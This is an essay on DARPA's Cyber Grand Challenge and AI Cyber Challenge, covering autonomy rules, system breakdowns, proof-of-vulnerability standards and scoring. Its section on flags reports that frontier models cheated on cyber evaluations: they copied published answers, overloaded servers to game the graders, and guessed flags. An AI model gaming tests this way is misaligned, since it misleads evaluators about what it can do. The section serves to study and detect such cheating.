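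## Running without human help

People build, install and switch on every cyber reasoning system, so a contest's ban on human help has to specify which acts it covers. Under DARPA's first definition, for the 2015 CGC qualifier, whether an act counted as help depended on what the person had learned from the challenges. DARPA chose a much stricter definition for the 2016 final and kept to it even when the leading machine stopped playing while its builders watched.

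### What a team could do in the qualifier

Something was likely to break during the 24-hour qualifier, so one team asked DARPA about nine ways its members might respond, listed from most to least reasonable. The team assumed its members were allowed to reboot servers and start scripts by hand, but not to find crashes themselves or fix up unreliable ones. It was unsure about the four in between.

DARPA replied in answer 111 of its FAQ, four weeks before the event, that the matter was clear-cut. If a person studies the challenge programs in the way the system is supposed to, the resulting knowledge is "fruit of the poisonous tree", and that person may not change the system afterwards. The phrase comes from American law, where a court can exclude evidence that police found only because of an earlier illegal search. DARPA then ruled on each example and added two of its own:

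| What the team does | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Reboots servers after a power, hardware or kernel failure | Allowed |
| Starts the system's scripts by hand | Allowed |
| Unpacks the challenges and packages the results | Allowed |
| Splits a large traffic recording before feeding it to the system | Allowed |
| Fixes a trivial bug, such as a misnamed variable, and restarts | Depends on how the team found the fix |
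| Changes the system to cope with a program's unexpected behaviour | Depends on how the team found the fix |
| Uses a debugger to discover that the system overlooked a crash, then fixes the bug responsible | Forbidden |
| Tests an unreliable proof against the program until it works, then reprograms the system to produce the better version | Forbidden |
| Finds a crash by hand | Forbidden |

Under this rule, the same one-line repair could be allowed or forbidden depending on what information the team used to make it. If a system crashed on the first program it received, its builders could read the crash report and correct the faulty line in their own code, but they could not examine the program itself to give the system better starting inputs.

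The rule protected what DARPA wanted to measure, the machine's reasoning about software, without penalizing a team for a power cut. But it was hard to enforce because teams ran the qualifier on their own computers. DARPA's FAQ mentions site visits, but a visitor can't tell what a programmer knows.

### Four policies for the final

The final was harder to design for, because the game would continue while a team worked on its machine. On 1 September 2015 DARPA asked for public comments and suggested four possible policies:

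- A team could debug its system at any time. The system would earn nothing while disconnected, and afterwards the team could no longer score on any program that DARPA had already released.
- DARPA would announce debugging breaks in advance. After each break, it would discard the old programs and hand out fresh ones.
- The final would be fully autonomous, and nobody could correct even a catastrophic error.
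- Teams could work on their systems for an initial period to make sure they ran correctly, then had to leave them alone.

The first policy applied the poisonous-tree idea to a live game, so teams lost more the later they made repairs. In DARPA's example, a team that debugged in the first second would give up one program, while a team that debugged in the final minute, after every program had been released, could score no more points. Scheduled breaks would have been more lenient, but DARPA would have needed a new set of programs for every stage. An initial debugging period would have caught mistakes that show up immediately but missed those that take hours to develop.

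DARPA announced on 27 May 2016, ten weeks before the final, that "All rounds of CFE [the final event] will be computed autonomously." It said it had considered the comments and watched the practice events. Teams had probably expected full autonomy, since one team had already assumed it in a question in the October 2015 FAQ. That team listed some of the engineering this would require, such as backup components and timers that detect when a program has hung, and asked whether DARPA recommended a particular approach, to which DARPA replied that it did not.

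To prepare, one team ran a "Chaos Monkey" on its own machine. The program corrupted memory and disks and shut down servers at random. The team worried that the resulting losses in practice matches would count against it. DARPA said they would not, but warned that it would not replace servers that failed during the final. DARPA also allowed some human help in the practice matches, so a team could reach the final without ever having left its machine alone for a whole day.

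### Mayhem stops playing

Mayhem's builders had not rehearsed a run that long. Vamosi interviewed three of them in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast. DARPA was passing some of the game's network traffic to the teams, and the builders noticed a round in which Mayhem had sent nothing. This alarmed them because they had programmed it to send something every round, even if only a sham attack to confuse its rivals. It sent nothing in the next rounds either. From outside, they could tell only that the servers were still warm and using power.

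Mayhem's team asked DARPA to reboot it, expecting it to reconnect by itself, but DARPA refused. The referees had paused the game and found no fault in the hardware or in their own software. Walker, the programme manager, said disaster recovery covered only those two kinds of failure. Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game", he said, and under the full-autonomy policy DARPA had to allow it.

In the 2015 qualifier, teams could reboot their servers after a failure, because restarting a computer reveals nothing about a challenge. DARPA refused to allow reboots in 2016, so the competition also tested whether the systems could keep running.

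The team never established the cause of Mayhem's failure. Officials told the team that Mayhem was submitting updates for rounds that had already finished, which the referee's interface rejected. This suggests that data was arriving faster than Mayhem could process it. One team member wondered whether a failing disk had slowed the main database, and another suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours. The team had little evidence to check either theory, because it had seen no point in keeping detailed logs for a one-time event. Mayhem seemed to recover near the end, because one of the programs had stayed in play long enough for a submission about ten rounds out of date to still be useful.

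Mayhem won even though, according to fuzyll (2016), an analyst who worked through DARPA's raw data, it did nothing for the last 30 or so of the 96 rounds. The round-by-round scores suggest that the trouble may have begun earlier. A typical round was worth about 2,800 points, and from round 38 onwards Mayhem's score was within 22 points of what fuzyll calculates for an idle machine in all but two rounds. Either it stalled sooner than fuzyll thought, or it was still making submissions that earned nothing.

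The breakdown did little damage to Mayhem's lead. Adding up those scores puts Mayhem 8,829 points ahead of Xandra after round 37, and it won by 8,006, so it lost only about 800 points of its lead over the remaining 58 rounds. This was partly because the scoring rules rewarded a machine for leaving its programs unpatched when nobody was attacking them.

### Three rehearsals for the AI Cyber Challenge

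The 2025 AIxCC rule was simpler than the qualifier's because teams had no access to their systems once a round opened. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also lists "No Phoning Home" among its guidelines for disqualification. But unlike Mayhem's builders, the finalists had three compulsory rehearsals under the same conditions as the final. The rehearsals opened on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June, and the scored round on 26 June.

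 None of the three counted towards the result. After each one, DARPA gave every team the data it had collected on that team's system.

The rounds grew in size. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) lists two challenges for the first round, with $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for language models. The organisers had already run internal rounds between January and March to test their own infrastructure.

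The team 42-b3yond-6ug had learned in the 2024 semifinal why this was useful. Each system had only one official run, and the team's did nothing on one or two of the five challenges because of errors in building the software. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) describes how the team then made stability its guiding principle, over the objections of members who wanted to try newer ideas, and what it still found in rehearsals.

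The team's main fuzzers stopped halfway through the first round because they had collected so many inputs that compressing and unpacking them took too long. Crashes also arrived faster than the system could sort them, and one analysis tool failed on code written in a newer version of C. The team added a component to trim the collection of inputs, but it was too slow in the second round. The system also reached the limits on how often it could query the language models, and the software that carried messages between its parts crashed under the load. Team Atlanta had similar trouble with outside models during the rehearsals, including exhausted quotas and unexplained downtime, and built ways to cope with each.

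After the third round, 42-b3yond-6ug had a nearly complete system that it was happy with. But DARPA had issued a new version of its guide on 6 June, the day after that round opened, which clarified the rules on duplicate submissions and updated the scoring. In response, the team wrote two new components to decide which patches to submit. It finished them very close to the deadline, with no practice round left to test them in.

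### What broke in the 2025 final

In the final, a bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's patch submission system held the team to 14.2 points for patches, according to Zhang and colleagues. The team had plenty of flaws to patch, since its 70.1 points for proofs of vulnerability were the second-highest score in that category. Trail of Bits scored only 52.4 for proofs but 100.9 for patches. The bug was probably in one of the late components, though neither account says so directly.

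Other systems stopped altogether. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases and recorded no activity from Trail of Bits' Buttercup after the third or from Theori's RoboDuck after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues give no cause for either. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases and finished nearly 80% ahead of Trail of Bits. It had a visible lead late in the second phase, but it gained most of its advantage after its closest competitors had stopped scoring. The Java results give some idea of how close the contest was before then, because the organisers released 22 of the 23 planted Java flaws in the first two phases. Team Atlanta scored 122.1 points in Java and Theori 106.3, a lead of 15%, compared with its 86% lead over Theori in the whole final. Team Atlanta's system,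 Atlantis, was unavailable for every challenge based on poi, a Java library that contained seven of the 23 flaws, so the Java lead might otherwise have been wider.

The winner's system, Atlantis, also nearly entered the final with a bug that could have caused a much worse failure. To avoid patching the organisers' fuzzing harnesses, it skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path. The team had already submitted its final version when, hours before the deadline, it discovered in a test that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects. Atlantis could have refused to patch any of those projects. The team fixed the rule and later learned that no project in the final had such a name.

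The breakdowns also affect cost comparisons. Buttercup's cost of $181 per point, which Trail of Bits (2025) presents as remarkable efficiency against Team Atlanta's $263, covers only the part of the final in which Buttercup was running. Nobody knows what its later points would have cost. RoboDuck, which also stopped early, cost even less, at $151 per point.

### A weak method or broken plumbing

An autonomous system can score low because its method doesn't work, or because the method works but something around it breaks. Zhang and colleagues found many failures of the second kind. Under laboratory conditions, a single basic technique could find about half the planted flaws, yet the finalists missed some of these. They estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

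Many of the obstacles had little to do with finding vulnerabilities. Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a server's disk. One flaw caused a crash only when an input was run a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran their proofs only once when checking them threw away valid ones.

Other cases are harder to classify. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and building Wireshark used up most of that. One of Atlantis's patching agents could repair a particular Wireshark flaw when tested alone, but not within the limit. The limit existed because Atlantis had to handle dozens of challenges at once, and dividing time among them was part of the contest task.

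How much a breakdown should count depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. A hospital that plans to leave a system running unattended needs to know that the system may stop on the third day. For a researcher who wants to know whether language models can find flaws in Java code, the same stoppage mostly makes the score less informative.

Researchers often can't use the records to distinguish between the two explanations. Teams uploaded only some of their logs, to avoid slowing their systems down, and the entries did not have to be in order. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers collect intermediate results and records of each system's decisions, so that researchers can later work out why a system failed. They also suggest that organisers enter simple systems for comparison. If a plain fuzzer also failed on Wireshark, for example, the size of the project would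 be a more likely explanation than any team's method.

### When testers can repair and rerun

If a tool crashes or a task turns out to be impossible, testers of frontier models can usually fix the set-up and run the test again. DARPA denied its finalists that option. AISI's misconfigured task shows why testers need it. No model could have solved the task, so counting it as a failure would have made the model look less capable than it was.

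Repairs make sense as part of elicitation when the purpose is to learn what an attacker could do with a model, since an attacker would also restart a crashed tool.

When people repair an agent during a run, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do if left alone. If a report gives only the final score, readers can't tell whether the agent worked for two days without trouble or needed repair every hour. That difference matters for an attack that has to run unattended, as it did for Mayhem.

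Repeated attempts can also inflate a score. In their laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues counted a success if any of three runs succeeded, which is reasonable for judging how hard a flaw is. But an agent with a one-in-three chance of solving a task in a single run has about a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three independent runs, since 1 − (2/3)³ is about 0.70. The contest finalists had one run. Testers who rerun only the failures introduce the same bias, even if they have a good reason for each rerun.

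DARPA wrote its 2015 rule for a different kind of machine, but the rule is useful here too. Restarting a dead server doesn't tell the agent anything about the task. But if a tester reads the transcript, sees that the agent overlooked a file, and adds the file to the instructions, the tester has done part of the agent's work. The new result may still be worth having as a measure of what a model and an expert can do together, but it no longer shows what the model can do alone.

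Testers could publish the score from the first run next to the score after repairs, along with a list of the repairs. A large gap between the scores would show that the agent had the skill but could not yet be trusted to run for long unsupervised.

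## What counts as proof, and flaws nobody planted

To get credit for finding a flaw in either competition, a system had to make the program fail where the referee could see it. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by designers of the CGC's scoring, explains that no known technique can list every flaw in a program that an attacker could use, so a referee has no answer key for checking a claim. There were too many submissions for experts to judge each claim, but a working attack proves the flaw without a judge. DARPA's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview v1.0* (2023) set the same condition for AIxCC, on the grounds that an automated competition needs automated scoring.

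In one part of the AIxCC final, the organisers sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and asked which were valid. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model's opinion and got nine and ten right, respectively. FuzzingBrain and Trail of Bits relied mainly on finding a proof that matched the report. Zhang and colleagues record no mistakes by either, but FuzzingBrain assessed only seven reports and Trail of Bits only one. A system can confirm a flaw by triggering it, but failing to trigger it doesn't show that the report is false.

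### From a crash to a stolen secret and back

In the 2015 CGC qualifier, a proof was an input that crashed the program by making it use memory it had no right to or run an invalid instruction. A crash takes a service down and often means an attacker could do something worse, but the rule did not require anyone to show that. The rule also did not cover flaws that leak data without a crash. Heartbleed let outsiders read parts of a server's memory while the server kept running, so an attack like it would normally have earned nothing.

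DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* describes the two stricter forms of proof that replaced the plain crash in the 2016 final. One was a controlled crash. The referee gave the proof two numbers at the start of each attempt. When the program crashed, one number had to be the address of the instruction it was trying to run, and the other had to be in one of the processor's registers, the small storage slots it uses for calculations. At least 20 of the 32 bits in each number had to match. An accidental crash would do that about once in a trillion tries if the values were random. The organisers used the controlled crash as a stand-in for a remote takeover because someone who can choose which instruction a program runs next is usually close to running their own code on the machine.

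The other form of proof was a leak, which represented the theft of a password or an encryption key. The proof had to retrieve four consecutive bytes from a private area of the program's memory. The referee filled this area with new random data each time the program started, so a machine could not reuse an answer from an earlier attempt.

Both forms of proof left out much of what a real attacker has to do. The referee supplied the secret's location, which a real attacker would have to find. A machine that had taken control of a program did not have to use that control for anything or hide what it had done. Flaws that only let an attacker shut a program down had counted in 2015 but no longer did.

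AIxCC returned to something closer to the 2015 rule. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a proof as input data that reproduces the crash in a harness. "Crash" now covered more, though, because the organisers built the projects with sanitizers, monitoring code that stops a program when it does something forbidden, even if it would otherwise have kept running. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a finalist's account of its own system, describes the task as finding an input that sets off a sanitizer. In Java, the planted flaws included ones that let a stranger reach files outside a permitted folder or run commands. Others made the program run out of time or memory.

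Like a good bug report, an AIxCC proof gives a maintainer something to run to see the failure. It doesn't show that an attacker would gain anything. It also doesn't show that an outsider could get the input to the faulty code in a real installation, because the harness delivers it there directly. A flaw that no harness reaches can't be proved under the competition's rules, and five of the 53 challenge projects went unscored because the organisers had supplied no harness for them.

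The choice of sanitizer also mattered. One flaw planted in dav1d, a video decoder, let a calculation produce a result too large for the space reserved for it. The sanitizer most people use for memory errors does not detect this, and Trail of Bits was the only finalist to handle the flaw successfully.

### A lucky guess and some discarded proofs

One CGC finalist had its machine guess at the secret bytes whenever it lacked a working attack, since a failed attempt carried no penalty. Price and colleagues report that one of these guesses was right. The referee's check had worked as designed, yet the machine had passed it without finding a flaw. The guessing also backfired at least twice, when the machine replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring.

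The rules made a correct guess less of a miracle than it sounds. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, but the proof could return four consecutive bytes from anywhere in the private area. If that area was a standard memory page of 4,096 bytes, it held 4,093 overlapping strings of four bytes, and the chance that a single guess matched one of them was about

4,093 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

The caps on attacks limited each machine to 1,800 attempts per round, or 172,800 over the 96 rounds. A machine that guessed every time would have had about a 15% chance of being right at least once. If the referee had required four particular bytes, the chance would have been about 0.004%.

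The game generated all its random numbers from one seed, so replaying the round would have produced the same secret, and the same guess would have been right again. Distinguishing a lucky guess from a real leak would have required a new secret.

In AIxCC, some systems threw away valid proofs because they ran each input only once. This happened with a flaw planted in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers. The flaw made a program release the same piece of memory twice, and the program crashed only on the second run. The CGC could not have had this problem, because DECREE started a fresh copy of the program for every connection. Organisers who ask for a reproducible failure therefore need to specify how many times they will run the input and whether the program restarts in between.

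Even a sound proof doesn't identify the flaw behind it. Five planted flaws in shadowsocks, a program for routing internet traffic through another computer, were in the same long function and differed only by line number. Systems that sorted crashes by function counted them as one. Team Atlanta had a related problem when it matched its proofs to two of the 13 bug reports, both of which were false.

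### Flaws the CGC's authors did not intend

Authors wrote the CGC's programs specially for the contest and had to supply a working proof for every flaw they planted. But half of the successful attacks that Thompson traced with the CGC Monitor did not work as the authors intended. Thompson (2018), in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse*, attributes this to unintended flaws in the programs.

In an April 2017 mailing list post, Chris Eagle, one of the designers of the CGC's scoring, gave a count that looks lower. Of the 82 sets of challenge programs in the final, the machines proved flaws in 20, and at least five of those 20 involved an unintended flaw. Both counts can be right, because Eagle counted programs while Thompson counted attacks, and one program could attract several attacks. Eagle's figure was also a minimum, given a year before Thompson's.

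The reason for requiring proofs also explains why unplanned flaws turned up. An author's proof shows that the planted flaw works, but nobody had a technique for showing that a program contained no others. People were still finding unplanned flaws years later. *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus* (Maroneze, 2019) describes running Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, on more than 240 CGC programs that Trail of Bits had adapted for Linux. Some of the bugs Frama-C found may have come from the adaptation.

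The competitors' replacement programs were another possible source of accidental flaws, since a patch can easily break something else. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting one. They learned from interviews that several teams had put back doors into their replacements to punish any rival that copied a patch instead of writing its own, but no rival was caught this way.

Attacks through unintended flaws were legitimate in the CGC, since its designers wanted scoring that favoured no particular method. Security researchers ordinarily look for flaws that nobody planted, so in that respect these attacks are better evidence of useful ability than attacks through planted flaws.

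Accidental flaws make it harder to say how difficult the machines' successes were. According to DARPA, the authors had instructions to make the final's programs harder than the qualifier's, but a machine that got in through an easier, accidental flaw avoided the difficulty the author had planned. Eagle wrote that most of the flaws the machines found were stack overflows, a very old and well-understood kind. In his opinion, only one successful proof had legitimately corrupted the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. The result of 20 out of 82 therefore counts the programs that machines broke, and even in those 20, the machines may not have solved some of the problems the authors had set.

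A machine could also break a program without locating the mistake in its code. Thompson points out that the finalists exploited specific flaws but mostly defended themselves with general hardening, so finding flaws had little connection with fixing them.

### Zero-days in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AIxCC organisers expected unplanted flaws because the systems were working on real software. Eight of the 48 scored challenge projects contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for zero-days.

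The difference between planted and natural flaws was not always clear. The organisers made most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones but changing them so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. A few of the planted flaws were real ones that the organisers had come across while preparing the contest or taken from unreported findings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. DARPA's *Arch Assembly Full* describes one of these as "organic" and says that no language model could have memorised a bug report for it.

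Published counts of the zero-days that the finalists discovered differ. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from August 2025, gives 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java. By February 2026, Zhang and colleagues had counted 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects, with every team finding at least one. Neither source explains the difference. The organisers may still have been sorting crashes in August, or some failures that were grouped together in the earlier count may have been counted separately in the later one.

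Most of the 25 are probably modest security flaws. Nearly all of the Java cases make a program run out of memory or call itself until it uses up its stack, which would let an attacker stop the program but not take it over. Four of the ten in C are calculations whose results are too large, and only two are labeled buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the space reserved for its data. Few of the 25 would have qualified as proofs in the 2016 final. Still, they are real bugs in software that people use. No machine in the CGC could have found bugs like that, because nobody used DECREE programs outside the contest.

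A proof of a zero-day is dangerous until a fix exists, so the organisers followed the usual practice of responsible disclosure, telling a project's maintainers privately and giving them time to repair the flaw before anyone released the details. Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest, coordinated this under DARPA's oversight. It worked with OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software, and ADALogics, a security firm.

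By February 2026, Zhang and colleagues had reported all the zero-days to the maintainers and were still working with them on the unpatched ones. They left the technical details out of their paper and write that releasing the competition's data also depends on DARPA's disclosure guidelines.

Some maintainers received a suggested patch as well as a report. The finalists produced patches for 12 of the 25 zero-days, compared with 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. By the August announcement, the maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed a flaw the finalists also found, which is good evidence that it was worth fixing.

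### Flags that models reach by other routes

Many cyber tests for frontier models use a flag as proof. The flag is a string the testers hide, and an agent that returns it has presumably broken into the place where they hid it. The secret bytes in the 2016 CGC worked much the same way, but they were new each time a program started. The flag in a published puzzle may stay the same for years, so anyone who gets it elsewhere can pass without breaking in.

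CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a language model to search its old test records for cases of cheating and had people confirm the successful ones. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide these cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic scoring without doing what the task was meant to measure.

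The contamination cases came from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past contests for people. Many of the puzzles have solutions online. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed three times by using an answer from the internet, and that its older model o3 had done so once. No other model did this. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one flag in a configuration file, where agents had found it.

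Grader gaming was more common. CVE-Bench asks an agent to attack a server through a particular known flaw, and its scorer checks for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. Several models stopped the server by overloading it instead of using the flaw. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of the records for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench and at least 0.3% for Cybench. The CGC's organisers had limited the number of attacks partly to prevent this sort of flooding.

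Models also tried to guess flags, as the CGC machine had guessed its four bytes. CAISI saw every model in that comparison guess on at least one Cybench task, and some guessed in most of their attempts. None succeeded, probably because a flag is usually much longer than four bytes and the scorer accepts only one answer.

Attempts to cheat are far more common than successes. AISI's reviewers look for attempts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figures, because the tasks and models were different. Even when an attempt fails, testers have to do the work of confirming that it failed. AISI warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

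Whether an unintended route should count depends on what the testers want to know. If the question is whether a model can take a server offline by any means, overloading it is a valid answer, just as an accidental flaw was a valid target in the CGC. But CVE-Bench is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit a specific flaw, and overloading the server doesn't show that. An answer copied from a website shows even less, because the model hasn't attacked anything.

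Testers can close a loophole once they know about it. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) describes two fixes by the benchmark's developers that lowered agents' success rates. There may be many more loopholes. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit scoring weaknesses scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Keeping the tasks private is not enough either. Angulo and colleagues argue that whether a model acquires an answer during a test depends on what it does in that run, so benchmark designers can't rule it out in advance for everyone who uses the benchmark. The agents in ExploitGym, for example, worked out how to produce correct flags during the run. Angulo and colleagues want testers to review the transcripts and report what they find alongside the score. CAISI's tool, described in its *Using transcript review tools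 to find cheating at scale*, can already mark a result as an "unintended solution".

Two practices from ordinary security work would catch some of these cases without anyone reading a transcript. Testers could generate a new flag for every run, as DARPA did with its secret bytes, so that a published answer would no longer work. They could also rerun a successful attack on a copy of the target with the intended flaw fixed. If the attack still works, the model got in some other way, and a person can then check whether it found a real flaw the testers had missed or only a weakness in the test.

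## How the Cyber Grand Challenge scored attack and defence

To rank the machines in the CGC, DARPA had to decide how many points to award for a proof or a patch, and how many to deduct when a patch slowed a program down. Price and colleagues designed the scoring to be fair, favouring no particular technique. A replacement program could lose points for using too much memory, but never for the method that had produced it. Scoring also had to resist collusion, so that teams would work on network defence rather than on exploiting the scoring system. It had to be relevant, imposing the same pressures that security products face in ordinary use, and automatic, with no expert judgement.

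### One formula

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers could not reward security alone. For each program, they multiplied three measurements:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well a machine's copy of the program still worked. Security depended on whether attacks on that copy succeeded. Evaluation measured attack and rose when the machine proved a flaw. The organisers added up a machine's scores for all the programs in the qualifier, and for every program in every round in the final.

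Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms to signal that all mattered equally and that excelling at one would not be enough to win. A program that no longer worked therefore earned nothing, whatever else the machine had achieved. Adding the terms would have let a machine make up for a broken program with good attacks.

The organisers measured availability with test cases, each containing an input and a check on the answer. Each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of these cases. The organisers also compared the replacement's processor time, memory use and file size with a baseline. Price and colleagues describe the baseline as the original program, but DARPA told competitors in 2015 that it was a version patched by a human expert.

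Availability was the lower of two scores, one for passing the tests and one for performance. The performance score depended only on the resource whose use had grown most, so a team couldn't make up for a slow program by making it small. In the qualifier, a replacement program could use 10% more time or memory without penalty. Beyond that, its score fell more than proportionally as use increased, reaching zero when use doubled. For the final, the designers cut the allowance to 5%, in line with what industry already required of security products. File size counted a quarter as much as the other resources.

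### The qualifier

The organisers tested each replacement program in the qualifier against two sets of attacks, the authors' own proofs and the proofs submitted by rival teams. Security was 0 if the replacement stopped none of the authors' proofs. Otherwise, the formula was

security = 1 + (reference + consensus) / 2

The reference score was the share of the authors' proofs that the replacement stopped. The consensus score was 1 if no rival's proof worked against the replacement and 0 if any did. The evaluation score was 2 if the machine had proved a flaw in the original program and 1 if it had not.

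Price and colleagues work through four strategies, assuming that every patch is perfect:

| Strategy | Availability × security × evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the program and prove a flaw | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Patch only | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Prove a flaw only | 1 × 0 × 2 | 0 |
| Return the original program | 1 × 0 × 1 | 0 |

A team could therefore do reasonably well with defence alone but could not score any points with attack alone. Under the draft formula that DARPA opened to public comment in December 2013, a machine that returned the original program would have earned at least 1 point. DARPA added the zero score in the version it published in March 2014.

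Much of the rest of the formula was meant to prevent cheating. Anyone could enter the qualifier online, so a dishonest team could have registered several fake teams. DARPA's FAQ lists some of the schemes it considered. Fake teams could plant secret flaws in their replacement programs for the real team to "discover", or submit only attacks that the real team already knew how to block.

DARPA therefore accepted one proof per program from each team and, for attack points, tested it only against the original program. Rivals' proofs could reduce a perfect security term of 2 to no lower than 1.5. When one team asked why DARPA didn't add the flaws competitors found to its reference set, DARPA replied that a cheater could then choose the attacks that decided everyone's security score.

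The formula still allowed superficial patches to score well. Shellphish points out in its Phrack article (2017) that a patched program had to stop only attacks written for the original, because no attacker could adapt to the patch. Rearranging how a program stored its data could therefore work very well in the qualifier without fixing any flaws.

Because the scoring multiplied its components, one weak result could sharply reduce a team's total. Trail of Bits' system found verified flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest number, and its patches ranked fourth for security. But its patched programs were the slowest among the top ten teams, and the system finished ninth with 21.36 points, two places short of the final.

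### The final

In the final, machines could keep changing their programs in response to attacks. The designers expected the authors' proofs to stop working after the first replacement, so they dropped them and relied on the competitors to attack one another. The terms became:

- security = 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy that round, and 1 if any rival did
- evaluation = 1 + x/6, where x is the number of rivals whose copies the machine breached

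The availability score kept the same form but also included wall-clock (elapsed) time, because the designers wanted to count the delay caused by filters that machines could place in front of their programs.

The most a program could earn in a round was still 4, which DARPA's interface displayed as 400, but a machine that did nothing no longer scored zero. A program it left unchanged earned 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 in a round when nobody breached it and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 when somebody did.

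A successful attack hurt the victim more than it helped the attacker. If a machine breached one rival and its own copy of the program stayed safe, its score for that program rose from 2 to about 2.33. A victim with no attack points dropped from 2 to 1. A machine had to breach all six rivals to double its score.

Defence raised a machine's score only if somebody attacked it. Price and colleagues imagine a final with just two machines, one of them idle. The other machine would score 2 whether it defended perfectly or did nothing, and 4 whether it only attacked or also defended.

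### When a patch was worth its cost

When a service was down for replacement, its availability and its whole score for that round were 0. The designers meant this to resemble real downtime and to discourage repeated replacements.

Suppose that a rival has breached a program and will keep breaching it for the remaining k rounds. The machine can leave the program alone or patch it:

leave it: 1 × k = k

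patch it: 0 + 2 × (k − 1) = 2(k − 1)

Patching is better when 2(k − 1) is greater than k, which means when k, the number of rounds left, is more than 2. With two rounds left the choices tie, and with ten left patching earns 18 against 10. DARPA had said it planned to keep every program in play for at least ten rounds, so a machine that noticed a breach early usually had time to benefit from patching. But the machine had to guess k, because it did not know when a program would leave the game.

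The calculation assumes that the patch works and does not reduce performance. If the patch lowers availability to 0.6, patching raises the total score only when k is more than 6. At 0.5 it never does, because the patched program scores 1 a round, the same as the breached one.

A machine that patched a program nobody had breached lost 2 points immediately. It regained 1 point for each later round in which the patch prevented a breach, so patching early improved its score only if rivals would otherwise have breached the program in more than two rounds.

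### What early patching cost

The machines broke only 20 of the 82 programs, so a machine lost 200 points on DARPA's scale for each of the other 62 it patched, and gained nothing. A machine that patched all 62 once, with perfect patches, would have lost 12,400 points, more than Mayhem's winning margin of 8,006.

Shellphish had expected far more breaches. Competitors had crashed about 70% of the programs in the qualifier, and Shellphish had been breaking about the same share of the practice programs, so the team assumed that a similar share would be breached in the final. On that assumption, patching everything made sense.

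In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. Withdrawing a patch meant another round of downtime. A timing error also made the machine submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds. Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

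Price and colleagues describe three other approaches without naming the teams. One machine generally patched only after signs of a breach, but it kept its replacements even when their availability score was zero. At the last minute, its builders had removed the code that reacted to poor availability. A second machine replaced all but three of its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them, and a third replaced half.

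The designers think a machine should have patched only after it detected a successful attack. Shellphish agrees this would have been the best policy but says such attacks were very hard to detect. DARPA's feedback included signs of programs misbehaving, but these didn't necessarily mean that a rival's attack had succeeded. Replaying the incoming traffic to check was also difficult.

Davidson, of Xandra's team, published a table of "defensive gains" that appears to show what each machine gained or lost by defending its programs instead of leaving them alone:

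| System | Programs never breached | Programs breached | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | 8,849 | 8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | 15,071 | 1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | 13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | 473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | 8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | 244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | 3,280 | −24,690 |

Only the top two machines gained points from defending. Xandra's defences earned the most points on programs that rivals breached, but it lost most of those points on programs that rivals did not breach. Mayhem patched only ten programs and lost almost nothing on the rest. By this accounting, Mayhem gained 6,742 more points from defence than Xandra did, which was most of its winning margin.

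### The machine that did nothing

The table sets Shellphish's recalculated totals for other strategies beside the actual scores:

| Machine | Points |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish, patching only after launching an attack (calculated) | 271,506 |
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Mechanical Phish, never patching (calculated) | 267,065 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| A machine that did nothing (calculated) | 255,678 |
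| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

A machine that did nothing would have beaten five of the seven finalists and taken the $750,000 third prize.

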